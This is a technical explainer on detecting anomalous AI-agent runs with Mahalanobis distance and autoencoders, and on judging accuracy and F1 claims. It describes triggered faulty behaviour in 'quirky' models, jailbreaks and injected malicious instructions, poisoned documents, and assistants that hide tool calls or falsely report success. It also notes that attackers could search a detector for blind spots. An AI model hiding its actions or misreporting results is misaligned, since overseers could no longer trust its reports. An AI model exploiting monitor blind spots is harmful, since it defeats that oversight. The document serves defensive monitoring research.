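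## How does Mahalanobis distance flag unusual behaviour, and where has it been tested?

Mahalanobis distance, which dates from 1936, measures how far a run is from the average relative to how much normal runs vary in that direction. This accounts for correlations between features. A standard Isolation Forest can miss broken correlations because it splits the data on one feature at a time.

### Distance in units of the normal spread

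The distance of a run x is

d(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)).

Here x is the run's list of features, and m lists their averages in the reference data. S is the covariance matrix, a square table with each feature's variance on the diagonal and, elsewhere, a measure of how each pair of features varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, S⁻¹, works like dividing by the spread. With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations between the run's value and the average.

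Suppose the support agent's tool calls and running time have a correlation of 0.9, because more calls usually take more time. Once both features are standardised, one run lies at (2, 2), with many calls and a long running time. Another lies at (2, −2), with many calls but an unusually short running time, as might happen if every call failed immediately. Both runs are √8 ≈ 2.83 from the average in ordinary distance.

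For two standardised features a and b with correlation ρ, the squared Mahalanobis distance is d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.9, the run at (2, 2) has d² = 0.8 / 0.19 = 4.2, so d is about 2.1. The run at (2, −2) has d² = 15.2 / 0.19 = 80, so d is about 8.9.

The difference arises because normal runs form a long, narrow ellipse. The variance is 1.9 along the long axis, where calls and time rise together, and 0.1 along the short axis. A distance of 2.83 therefore becomes 2.83/√1.9 = 2.1 along the long axis and 2.83/√0.1 = 8.9 along the short one. With more features there are more of these axes, called principal components, and d² is the sum, over all axes, of the squared distance along each axis divided by the variance along it.

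Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit, unlike an Isolation Forest score. On tool calls alone, the forty-lookup run is 43 standard deviations above the average of the other five example runs. A forest built from those five would give it the same score as the refund run. The wrong-order run is still close to the average.

### Turning a distance into a threshold

Mahalanobis distance is closely linked to the Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several features. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, set out the connection. If p(x) is the density of a Gaussian with mean m and covariance S over D features, then

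−log p(x) = ½d² + ½ log|S| + ½D log 2π,

where |S| is the determinant of S. Only the first term depends on the run, so ranking runs by distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under that Gaussian.

If normal runs follow a Gaussian distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with D degrees of freedom, which gives a threshold without labelled failures. With two features, 99% of normal runs have d² below 9.2, so 9.2 can serve as the threshold. The run at (2, −2) raises an alert, but the run at (2, 2) does not, since about 12% of normal runs lie at least as far out. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this rule to flag unusual situations encountered by programs that learn by trial and error.

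Real features are often not Gaussian. Suppose running times are skewed so that their logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold meant to flag 1% of normal runs then flags 2.4%, and one meant to flag 0.1% flags 1.5%. All of these false alarms are slow runs, because even a run that took no time would be only 0.8 standard deviations below the average, too close to trigger an alert. Taking logarithms first corrects the false alarm rates in this case.

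Data with several clusters cause a different error. If half of the support agent's runs are order queries with ten calls and half are policy questions with one call, the average lies between the two groups. A run with five or six calls and a medium-length reply is unlike either group, but its distance is close to zero because it is near the average. A run with ten calls and a long reply still stands out, because it breaks the correlation between calls and reply length.

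The threshold can be set from healthy runs that were not used to compute m and S, instead of from the chi-squared rule. This corrects the false-positive rate but doesn't change how runs are ranked, so the run between the two clusters still scores near zero. A common solution is to compute a separate mean for each known kind of run, share one covariance matrix among them, and score each run by its distance to the nearest mean.

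### Too many features for too few runs

A covariance matrix for p features has p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries. The 16 trace features of Pathak and colleagues give 136 entries, an embedding of 384 numbers gives 73,920, and the 4,096 activations per token in one layer of Llama 3 8B give about 8.4 million.

Estimation errors matter even with few features. With 16 Gaussian features and 50 reference runs, a chi-squared threshold meant to flag 1% of normal runs flags about a fifth of new normal runs, because the sample happens to understate the variance in some directions and dividing by that variance exaggerates distances.

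With 384 features and 500 runs, the reference runs have an average d² of 383, but new normal runs average about 1,680. A threshold based on the reference runs' own distances would therefore flag almost every new run, including normal ones. With only 100 runs, the distance can't be computed, because the sample doesn't vary in at least 285 directions and the covariance matrix has no inverse.

A similar problem may have affected *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), a study of inspection robots. Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar runs with 100% accuracy, but the study found it prone to overfitting the calibration set. Results from Li, Zhu and colleagues suggest how much data is enough. They fitted Gaussians to the 768 activations in each layer of small language models, and accuracy levelled off once they used about 1,000 sentences.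 At about 15 tokens per sentence, this gives roughly 20 examples per feature.

Shrinkage makes the covariance matrix invertible by moving it closer to a simpler one. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) adds a constant λ to every diagonal entry before inverting, which raises the variance along every axis by λ. In the two-feature example, λ = 0.1 lowers the distance of the run at (2, −2) from 8.9 to 6.3 but barely changes the other run's distance. Too much shrinkage therefore makes broken correlations harder to detect. The Ledoit–Wolf method estimates a suitable amount of shrinkage from the data.

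A more drastic option is to ignore correlations and keep only the diagonal of the covariance matrix. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) does this within each layer of a model, then uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to combine the layers' scores. Estimating only the diagonal takes far less data, but the runs at (2, 2) and (2, −2) would then both have a distance of 2.83.

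Contaminated reference data need a different remedy. Suppose 90 of 100 reference runs are healthy, with a feature that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 10 are stuck in loops, with a value of 10. The loops raise the overall mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 3.1, so each loop is only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean. Even if their value were a million, their distance could not exceed 3. Robust estimators such as the minimum covariance determinant address this by computing m and S from only the most tightly clustered subset of runs. They still require more runs than features.

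### Which directions carry the anomaly?

Another way to reduce the number of features is to keep only the principal components with the largest variance. *TrajGuard* (2026) does this, and adds shrinkage, to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. This method can miss an anomaly that lies in a discarded direction. In the two-feature example, the first principal component is the long axis of the ellipse, and the run at (2, −2) has a distance of zero along that axis.

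The evidence on where anomalies lie is mixed. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* places the most revealing anomalies in dimensions that hardly vary during normal processing. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found the opposite when a network trained on one set of photographs had to recognise that similar photographs came from another set. The unfamiliar images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance. Both sets had similar distances in the remaining directions, which were so numerous that their sum obscured the difference.

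Their solution, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background score:

RMD_k(x) = MD_k(x) − MD₀(x).

MD_k is the squared distance to the mean of group k, and MD₀ is the squared distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the reference data, ignoring groups. The score is the smallest RMD_k over the groups. Directions in which the groups don't differ contribute about equally to both terms, so they cancel out. On the photographs, AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81. In a test closer to the support agent, where the task was to detect user requests outside a known list of intents, it rose from 0.75 to 0.92 with a general-purpose language model. After that model was trained further on the known intents, plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.98 and the relative version had no advantage.

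The method needs at least two groups of reference traces, because with a single group the two terms are identical and every run scores zero. A team would first have to sort its traces into groups, for example by type of ticket.

The lengths of the activation vectors can also distort the distance. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that these lengths vary strongly in image classifiers, which violates the Gaussian assumption and makes results differ from model to model. Scaling every vector to length 1 improved detection consistently across 44 models.

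### Training a model to be wrong for Bob

The most detailed tests on language models use question answering. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer two-choice questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule counts a sum as true only if its first digit is one too high, as in 25 + 31 = 66. In another task, the rule judges whether one sentence contradicts another by checking for words such as "not" and "never". They trained 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 tasks.

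For each layer, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from that layer's activations. They fitted the detector's Gaussian to the probes' outputs, one number per layer, rather than to the raw activations. This reduces the number of features from thousands to a few dozen, which largely avoids the covariance problem.

The reference data were Alice's easy questions, and the test was to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. AUROC averaged 0.90 to 0.95 over 11 tasks, depending on the type of probe. It was close to 1 on most tasks where the models clearly behaved differently for Bob. A modified distance that subtracts the diagonal from the covariance matrix did slightly worse, at 0.88 to 0.91.

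Both groups in the test were hard questions, so these figures don't show whether a threshold set on easy questions would work. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold may be difficult to choose when correct answers to hard questions should also count as normal. A detector fitted to simple parcel queries would have the same problem when customers started asking about customs forms.

### What changed with more names

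Every reference prompt in that experiment contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed by flagging the unfamiliar name, without measuring anything about how the model reached its answer.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The reference data contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test used twelve other names of each kind, so every name in the test was new to the detector. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations, the additional names improved AUROC only on modular addition (addition that wraps around at a fixed number). On the other tasks, AUROC stayed the same or fell, often by a lot.

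Mean AUROC on Mistral 7B was 0.828 on questions where both rules gave the same answer and 0.790 where they differed, so the detector did not depend on the answer being wrong. It may have detected the faulty rule or just the kind of name that triggered it, since the models had to learn which names were Bob-like to switch rules.

Mean AUROC over all questions was 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores differed sharply between tasks, as the figures for Mahalanobis distance on raw activations show.

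| Task | Llama, average layer | Llama, layer 10 | Llama, layers combined | Mistral, average layer | Mistral, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.925 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.891 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.907 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.899 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.936 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.875 | 0.955 |
| Squaring | 0.930 | 0.915 | 1.000 | – | – |
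| Hemisphere of a city | 0.513 | 0.616 | 0.517 | 0.812 | 0.796 |
| Population of a city | 0.504 | 0.621 | 0.491 | 0.867 | 0.947 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.532 | 0.503 | 0.541 | 0.597 | 0.718 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.525 | 0.531 | 0.532 | 0.549 | 0.726 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.419 | 0.517 | 0.365 | 0.464 | 0.384 |

On Llama, combining the layers gave almost perfect detection for arithmetic and roughly chance or worse for everything else. Johnston and colleagues report that Llama never learned to behave differently for Bob on two of the other tasks, SciQ and hemisphere, so there was little to detect. They say they excluded such cases, but the mean of 0.741 matches the table only if both tasks are included. Without them it would be 0.816, so the apparent gap between the two models may partly reflect tasks where Llama had no anomalous behaviour. Detection also failed on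 sentiment and population, where Llama did learn Bob's rule.

Another flaw in SciQ and population is that the correct answers differ greatly between the easy questions and the hard test questions. In SciQ, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard test questions. Normal test questions therefore differed from the reference data for reasons unrelated to Bob. If Bob's rule led the model to answer "true" more often, his questions could look more normal than Alice's, which may be why some AUROC values fell well below 0.5.

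Other detectors did not resolve the inconsistency. Local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data are around a case with how crowded they are around its neighbours, averaged 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. Its results correlated at 0.97 with those of Mahalanobis distance, so the two methods succeeded and failed on largely the same tasks. Changing the features sometimes helped more. On the implication task with Mistral, local outlier factor scored 0.513 using activations and 0.957 using estimates of how much each part of the model affected the answer.

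### The risk of choosing the best layer

In the published tables, the best layer is 10 for Llama and 25 for Mistral. On the population task, layer 10 has an AUROC of 0.621, while the average across layers is 0.504. Choosing a layer by its test score requires labelled anomalies, and chance can inflate the chosen layer's score. If 32 layers carried no information and their errors were independent, the best AUROC on 100 normal and 100 anomalous cases would typically be about 0.58.

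A layer that works well for one model may not suit another. In the study by Li, Zhu and colleagues, the best layer for recognising unacceptable sentences was the ninth in BERT, the eleventh in RoBERTa and the sixth in XLNet, although all three models have 12 layers.

*TrajGuard* reduces the risk by choosing its layers using a separate set of jailbreaks that shares no prompts or attack templates with the test set. This avoids tuning on the test data but still requires known attacks. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) skips the usual step of weighting layers using examples of anomalies, because that step can bias a detector towards those examples. A team with no known failures can combine all layers using a rule fixed in advance.

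### Tests closer to agents

The quirky models answered single questions and did not call tools or act over several steps. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer to testing agents, because two of its seven kinds of failure involve tool use. In one, an assistant claims that a function call succeeded when it returned an error, or pretends that a missing function exists. In the other, it hides calls that it made, such as one that sent a user's data to a third party.

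A guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, was trained without examples of any of the seven failures. It detected 39% of them on average at a low false-positive rate. Adding perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, and Mahalanobis distance on internal activations raised this to 45%.

Direct tests on language-model agents are scarce. The clearest is *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026), which replayed 80 recorded web-browsing tasks through the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and inserted a malicious instruction into one step of each, in a banner on the screenshot, in the page's underlying text or in a tool's output. Mahalanobis distance on the model's activations had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.58 in almost every setting, close to the 0.5 expected from chance, with one exception at 0.789.

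A supervised probe reached 0.998 on the banners, so the activations differed when a banner was present. Further checks by Li, Fan and Zhuang left open whether the probe had detected malicious content or only the banner. Mahalanobis distance may have done poorly partly because it had too little data, since the training split held only about 440 clean steps and each layer has 3,584 activations per token. The test measured whether an instruction was present, not whether an agent obeyed it. The model saw the correct earlier actions at every step, so its own mistakes could not build up as they would in a live run.

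Results for robots are more favourable. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which detects task failures in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, recommends Mahalanobis distance as a good default because it needs no additional training. But a robot arm's repeated movements are probably easier to describe with one average and one covariance matrix than a support agent's varied conversations.

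Two related detectors, k-nearest neighbours and local outlier factor, also score a case by its distance from others. In Ma and colleagues' escape rooms, neither ranked agents' actions significantly better than chance. Both used a mixture of telemetry and embeddings, so their failure is little evidence of how Mahalanobis distance would perform on a few well-chosen counts and timings.

No published study appears to have tested Mahalanobis distance on counts and timings from complete traces of language-model agents. Such a test would be easy to run, because 500 healthy traces would give a fairly stable covariance matrix for 16 features, and it would not require access to the model's activations.

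## How does an autoencoder flag unusual behaviour, and when does it miss?

An autoencoder compresses a run and then rebuilds it. The run's anomaly score is the reconstruction error, or how much the rebuilt copy differs from the original. The compressed version holds fewer numbers than the input, so the network can make good copies only by using regularities in the reference data, such as runs with more tool calls usually taking longer. When a new run breaks those regularities, the error is usually larger.

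### Compressing a run and rebuilding it

The first half of the network, the encoder g, turns a run x with n features into a shorter list of numbers, the code z = g(x). The second half, the decoder h, turns the code back into n features, x̂ = h(z). The layer that holds the code is the bottleneck. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, write the reconstruction error as

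L(x, x̂) = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to lower the average error over the reference data. The weights then stay fixed, and the same formula scores new runs.

If the support agent's tool calls and running time are standardised and have a correlation of 0.9, the best linear autoencoder with a one-number bottleneck averages the two features and outputs that average as its reconstruction of each.

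| Run | Input | Code | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many calls, long time | (2, 2) | 2 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Fairly many calls, slightly quick | (1.5, 1.1) | 1.3 | (1.3, 1.3) | 0.04 |
| Many calls, short time | (2, −2) | 0 | (0, 0) | 4 |

Normal runs have an average error of 0.05, so the run at (2, −2) stands out clearly.

An autoencoder can miss anomalies if its bottleneck is too wide. With two numbers in the code, this network could copy any run perfectly. *ODBAE* (2022) points out that a network that rebuilds its data completely gives every training point an error of zero, so the error can't separate unusual points from ordinary ones. If the bottleneck is too narrow, the network loses ordinary variation and healthy runs start to look anomalous.

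### How the error relates to Mahalanobis distance

The averaging rule is principal component analysis in another form. Bouman and Heskes set out the general proof. When a linear autoencoder has reached its lowest possible error, its encoder and decoder together project each run onto the q principal components with the largest variance, where q is the size of the code. The error therefore comes entirely from the discarded components. If yₖ is the run's position along component k and λₖ is the variance there, then

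n × L = Σ yₖ² over the discarded components, while d² = Σ yₖ²/λₖ over all components,

where d is the Mahalanobis distance.

The autoencoder's error does not divide by variance, so a small but very unusual deviation adds little to it. *Deep Multi-Task Learning for Anomalous Driving Detection* (2019) corrects for this by fitting a Gaussian to the reconstruction errors and using their Mahalanobis distance as the score.

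Leaving out the retained components has worse consequences. Measured against the other five example runs, the forty-lookup run is 42.9 standard deviations above average in tool calls and 38.9 in duration. Its code is 40.9 and its copy is (40.9, 40.9), so its error is about 4, the same as for the run at (2, −2), even though it is 20 times as far from the average. A threshold based on the five healthy-looking runs would still catch it, because their errors are all below 0.01. But if the run had taken 64.8 seconds instead of 59.2, its error would have been zero.

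### Curved, variational and recurrent autoencoders

Most autoencoders apply a nonlinear function between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the network fit normal data that lies along a curve. A code of one number can then describe runs whose duration rises slowly at first and steeply later.

A variational autoencoder maps each run to a range of codes instead of a single code. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder uses a random value drawn from the bell curve they define. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, which is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) for each number. The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, so it pulls the codes of normal runs into one compact region. Ruff and colleagues note that the method derives from a probabilistic model, in which a high reconstruction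 error usually indicates a region of low density.

A high penalty can itself indicate an anomaly. A run with μ = 40 and σ = 1 has a penalty of 800, however well the decoder rebuilds it. Some detectors don't use the penalty. For example, the alert rule in *Trustworthy Intrusion Detection* (2024), a paper on attacks on computer networks, compares only the squared reconstruction error with a threshold.

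A recurrent autoencoder reads a trace one step at a time. A common type is the LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which keeps a list of numbers called its state and updates it at every step. In *LSTM-based Encoder-Decoder for Multi-sensor Anomaly Detection* (2016), the encoder's final state is the code for the whole sequence, and the decoder starts from that state and rebuilds the sequence in reverse. Because the state depends on which steps came first, a reply sent before the order lookup can produce a high error even if the trace contains all the usual steps.

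The score usually averages the error over the steps, which hides a single bad step, as averaging embeddings does. If the error on one step of a 20-step trace is 20 times its usual size, the average only about doubles. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), a study of machine sensors, averages in this way and sets the threshold at the mean training error plus a multiple of its standard deviation, such as 2.5. If errors followed a bell curve, a multiple of 2.5 would flag 0.6% of normal cases. But squared errors are skewed, and the share would be 3.3% if each error were the square of one normally distributed deviation.

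### LumiMAS: three autoencoders and seven kinds of failure

LumiMAS, a monitoring system by Solomon and colleagues, provides the fullest test of autoencoders on agents. Its execution and text detectors are LSTM autoencoders that process each run both forwards and backwards. The combined detector is a third autoencoder that compresses and rebuilds the codes from the first two. For a trip-planning application, those codes have 64 and 32 numbers, and the combined detector compresses all 96 to 80.

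The combined detector's score is therefore the error in rebuilding the codes. It leaves out the first two networks' error in rebuilding the run itself, so it can miss a fault that produces ordinary codes but a poor copy of the run.

Solomon and colleagues built two applications to provoke faults that are hard to produce on demand. In the first, one agent answers a question about a passage, a second checks the answer against the passage, and a third guesses the question from the answer. Comparing the agents' outputs with the known answers shows where an agent has invented something. The second application uses multiple-choice questions in which the wrong options reflect stereotypes.

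The other five scenarios are attacks. Earlier sections described four of them: the unparseable output, the instruction triggered by a name, the deceptive links and the poisoned documents. The fifth adds false information to a user's request for a trip plan.

The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate, averaged over five training runs, with GPT-4o mini as the agents' backbone.

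| Scenario | Execution figures | Text embeddings | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 63.8% / 12.8% | 63.2% / 20.0% | 64.6% / 11.6% |
| Bias | 63.4% / 46.2% | 66.6% / 44.2% | 65.4% / 32.6% |
| False information | 90.0% / 40.0% | 96.4% / 23.4% | 88.4% / 23.8% |
| Unparseable output | 100% / 40.0% | 94.6% / 23.4% | 100% / 23.8% |
| Instruction tied to a name | 57.8% / 40.0% | 68.4% / 23.4% | 64.2% / 23.8% |
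| Deceptive links | 97.2% / 8.6% | 91.2% / 9.2% | 94.2% / 6.0% |
| Poisoned documents | 80.0% / 75.4% | 71.2% / 28.2% | 60.8% / 65.4% |
| Average | 78.9% / 37.6% | 78.8% / 24.5% | 76.8% / 26.7% |

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. The execution detector flagged 80.0% of runs with poisoned documents but also 75.4% of normal runs, so its alerts barely helped distinguish the two.

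Solomon and colleagues describe the combined detector as the most stable, but on average the text detector caught more failures and raised fewer false alarms. Its accuracy was 77.1%, against 75.0% for the combined detector. The poisoned documents account for this difference. Without them, the combined detector would lead by 79.6% to 78.1%. A team that doesn't know which faults to expect has little reason, from these results, to prefer the more complicated detector.

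Performance also depended heavily on the application. Solomon and colleagues repeated the false-information attack in LangGraph, a different framework for building agents. In a story-writing application, the combined detector caught 99% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%, but in the trip planner it caught 74% with a false-positive rate of 38%. A team therefore can't assume that a detection rate reported for one application will hold for its own agent, even against the same type of attack.

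### Speed, and what it costs to reduce false alarms

The combined detector took 0.057 seconds on average to score a run, and the execution detector took about 0.006. Solomon and colleagues compared them with GPT-4o, which they prompted to check each agent's input and output for listed types of failure. GPT-4o took 8.4 seconds and had an average accuracy of 70.6%. It was far more accurate than the combined detector at detecting bias (90.7% against 66.4%). The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoders, because Solomon and colleagues chose the detectors' thresholds using labelled failures of the kind being tested.

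Training is also quick. For the trip planner, the combined detector took 68 minutes to train on an ordinary processor or less than five minutes on a graphics card, and the execution detector took about one minute on an ordinary processor.

To reduce false alarms, Solomon and colleagues had a language model review each alert and dismiss those that looked harmless. In this test, the combined detector's average false-positive rate fell from 27.9% to 10.0%. Its detection rate also fell, from 76.3% to 67.6%, a larger loss than the "slight decrease" they describe. The average reported latency rose to about 10 seconds, so the speed advantage over GPT-4o disappeared. A team could still save money, because the language model reads only the runs that raised an alert.

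Changes to the agents can also make a trained detector flag most normal runs as unusual. When Solomon and colleagues gave the trip planner's agents a new weather tool, the false-positive rate rose from 25% to 89%, because the network had not been trained on runs with that tool and rebuilt them badly. Rewording one agent's description raised the rate only to 27%. The researchers recommend retraining after a change like the new tool, but this requires new reference runs, and collecting them takes longer than the roughly one hour of training.

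### When the network also rebuilds anomalies

An autoencoder can rebuild unusual runs well too, because training rewards it for rebuilding normal runs but doesn't penalise it for rebuilding others. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why anomalies can have low errors. An anomaly may consist of the same parts as normal data, such as the edges in an image. The decoder may also be powerful enough to rebuild inputs from codes that did not occur in training. The first reason applies to the support agent's reply with the wrong address, because the agent uses every phrase in it daily.

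Bouman and Heskes show that an autoencoder's reconstruction error can be low even far from all normal data. A linear autoencoder perfectly reconstructs any point on its retained components, however far out, including a version of the forty-lookup run that takes 64.8 seconds. A ReLU network can do the same beyond the edge of its training data, where it becomes linear because moving further out no longer switches any of its units on or off.

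In experiments that mapped reconstruction error over the whole plane, small networks trained on two-dimensional data reconstructed some points well outside that data almost perfectly. When the data formed two clusters, the networks did the same for points between them. Sigmoid functions, which level off at high and low inputs, largely prevented the low error outside the data but still left an area of low error between the clusters. An autoencoder could therefore miss a run halfway between the support agent's order queries and its policy questions, as a single Mahalanobis distance does.

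Bouman and Heskes then trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and searched its codes for unusual images that it would reconstruct well. One code produced an image that resembled none of the three digits. That image's reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47.

That search shows that these blind spots exist, but it doesn't measure how often a real anomaly falls into one. Bouman and Heskes also found that the problem depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and that blind spots sometimes disappeared during one pass through the training data and returned in the next. A team with only normal traces wouldn't notice this, because it has no failures to test the detector on. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching a trained network for codes that produce outputs far from normal data but with low reconstruction error,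 though an attacker with access to the detector could run the same search.

### Memory as a remedy

Gong and colleagues restrict what the decoder can receive. Their network, MemAE, stores N typical codes m₁, …, m_N, which it learns from normal data. For a new input, it compares the code z with every stored code and gives the most similar ones the highest weights. It sets weights below a small cutoff to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and passes the decoder the blend

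ẑ = w₁m₁ + … + w_N m_N.

The decoder always works from a mixture of stored codes for normal data, so an anomaly should come out looking like normal data. The experiments used 100 stored codes for handwritten digits and 500 for small photographs.

In the support agent's example, the healthy runs' codes are all below 1.6. With a memory of those codes, the decoder could never receive the forty-lookup run's code of 40.9. It would output at most (1.6, 1.6), so the error would rise from about 4 to at least 1,500. A blend of two very different normal codes could still rebuild an unusual run that lies between them, although the cutoff makes complicated blends less likely.

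*Improving unsupervised anomaly localization by applying multi-scale memories to autoencoders* (2020) adds separate memories for coarse and fine detail in images, which gives the decoder more normal patterns to draw on. Bouman and Heskes accept that a memory can limit reconstruction outside the normal range, but say it severely reduces the network's ability to rebuild normal data and complicates training. In agent monitoring, this would probably cause more false alarms on rare but legitimate requests that resemble none of the stored codes.

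### Complicated healthy runs and simple failures

Reconstruction error depends on how hard a run is to compress as well as how unusual it is. Long runs are harder to compress, and *Trajectory Guard* reports more false alarms on runs of more than ten steps.

One remedy is to compare each run's error with the errors of similar runs. *ARES* (2022) shows that normal cases of different kinds can have very different errors, so its score takes into account the errors of the reference cases with the closest codes. An error of 0.1 is suspicious if those cases have errors around 0.02, but ordinary if their errors are around 0.06. For agents, a simpler version would be to set a separate threshold for each range of trace lengths.

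The opposite problem arises when a failure is easy for the autoencoder to rebuild. Adebayo (2025), in *The Blind Spot of BGP Anomaly Detection*, trained an LSTM autoencoder on normal traffic from BGP, the system internet networks use to share which routes are available. The threshold was the 99th percentile of the errors on normal validation data. The autoencoder caught 98.2% of a simulated storm of chaotic route changes, but none of the 2005 Moscow blackout or the 2003 Slammer worm, and under 1% of the 2017 WannaCry attack.

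Adebayo says the autoencoder missed the blackout because routers without power stop sending updates. This leaves a sequence of near-zero values that is easier to rebuild than ordinary traffic, and its error was below the normal median. He explains the Slammer result similarly, since the worm overloaded routers until they dropped their connections. WannaCry looked too much like normal traffic. These results come from a single preprint about one network, and Adebayo designed the storm to be detectable, so the gap between 98% and zero is probably larger than is typical.

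A support agent that reads a ticket and then stops, or sends the same empty reply to everyone, would fail the way the blackout did. A check for unusually low errors might catch such runs, and so would a rule that every ticket needs a reply of at least a few words.

### Anomalies in the reference data

Autoencoders can also learn to rebuild anomalies in their training data. Bouman and Heskes cite several studies that found this happens fairly easily.

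Squared error makes this problem worse because it gives large errors extra weight. Suppose that 1% of the reference runs are loops and that, early in training, the network rebuilds them with 100 times the usual squared error. Those runs account for about half of the total error, so learning to rebuild them can reduce the total as much as improving on all the healthy runs together. If the bottleneck has enough capacity to encode the loops, their errors become low, and the detector will pass the next loop as normal.

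Removing the runs with the highest errors early in training and then restarting can help, but it also removes rare healthy runs. Known failures should be removed from the reference data before training, even if there are too few to train a classifier.

### How the three detectors compare

The table assumes that the features contain some sign of the fault, unlike the counts and timings of the wrong-order run.

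| | Isolation Forest | Mahalanobis distance | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as unusual | A run that a few random cuts separate from the rest | A run far from the average, relative to the normal spread and correlations | A run that the network rebuilds badly from a short code |
| Reference data | A few hundred runs; each tree typically uses 256 | More runs than features, and preferably about 20 per feature | Usually thousands of runs; Solomon and colleagues simulated over 2,000 per application |
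| Cost | Very low; under 1 millisecond per trace in *Trajectory Guard* | Very low for a few features; the covariance matrix becomes large for embeddings | Minutes to about an hour of training, then about 3 to 300 milliseconds per run in LumiMAS, depending on the detector and application |
| Main blind spot | Broken correlations, and how far a run lies outside the reference range | Runs between separate groups of normal runs | Anomalies that are simple, or that follow patterns the network can extend |

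The reconstruction error and the code can each reveal anomalies that the other misses. The run at (2, −2) has a code of exactly zero, the most ordinary code possible, so only its reconstruction error shows that it is unusual. The forty-lookup run has a modest error but an extreme code. A detector that combines the reconstruction error with the Mahalanobis distance of the code would catch both. Bouman and Heskes warn that this doesn't always work, because some anomalies have both a low error and a code close to those of normal data.

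## What does a high accuracy or F1 score establish?

A detector that gives every trace the same label can reach an accuracy of 95% or an F1 of 0.9 if the test set has the right mix of normal and anomalous cases. A published score therefore means little unless the reader knows what such a detector would score on the same test set.

### Scores that take no skill

Let π be the base rate, the share of test cases that are anomalies. A detector that never raises an alert is right only about the normal cases, so its accuracy is 1 − π. Flagging every case gives an accuracy of π, so a detector can achieve the larger of the two by always giving the more common answer.

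F1 behaves differently. Without alerts there are no true positives, and F1 is 0. Flagging everything gives a detection rate of 1 and a precision of π, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

If a share π of the cases are anomalies, flagging a random share q of all cases gives a precision of π and a detection rate of q. F1 is then 2πq / (π + q), which rises with q. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a classifier with no information always maximises its expected F1 by flagging every case.

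| Base rate | Accuracy of the more common answer | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.10 |
| 16.5% | 83.5% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 62% | 62% | 0.76 |
| 86.3% | 86.3% | 0.93 |

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found base rates ranging from 16.5% to 86.3%. An F1 of 0.8 would be a strong result at 16.5%, but at 86.3%, flagging everything would score higher. None of the evaluations measured how scores changed with the base rate.

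Choosing a threshold to maximise F1 can also make a weak detector flag too many cases. Lipton and colleagues show that if a detector outputs accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 it can achieve. A detector whose highest F1 is 0.67 should therefore flag every case with at least a 33% chance of being an anomaly. If half the cases are anomalies and the detector can't tell them apart from the rest, it gives every case a 50% chance and flags them all.

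This may explain some of the high false-positive rates in LumiMAS, which set its thresholds this way on runs that were half anomalous. On poisoned documents, its execution detector had a true-positive rate of 80.0% and a false-positive rate of 75.4%. These rates give an F1 of 0.63, slightly below the 0.67 that flagging every run would give.

Ma and colleagues compared their detectors with random guessing, and k-nearest neighbours beat it significantly on F1 but not on AUROC.

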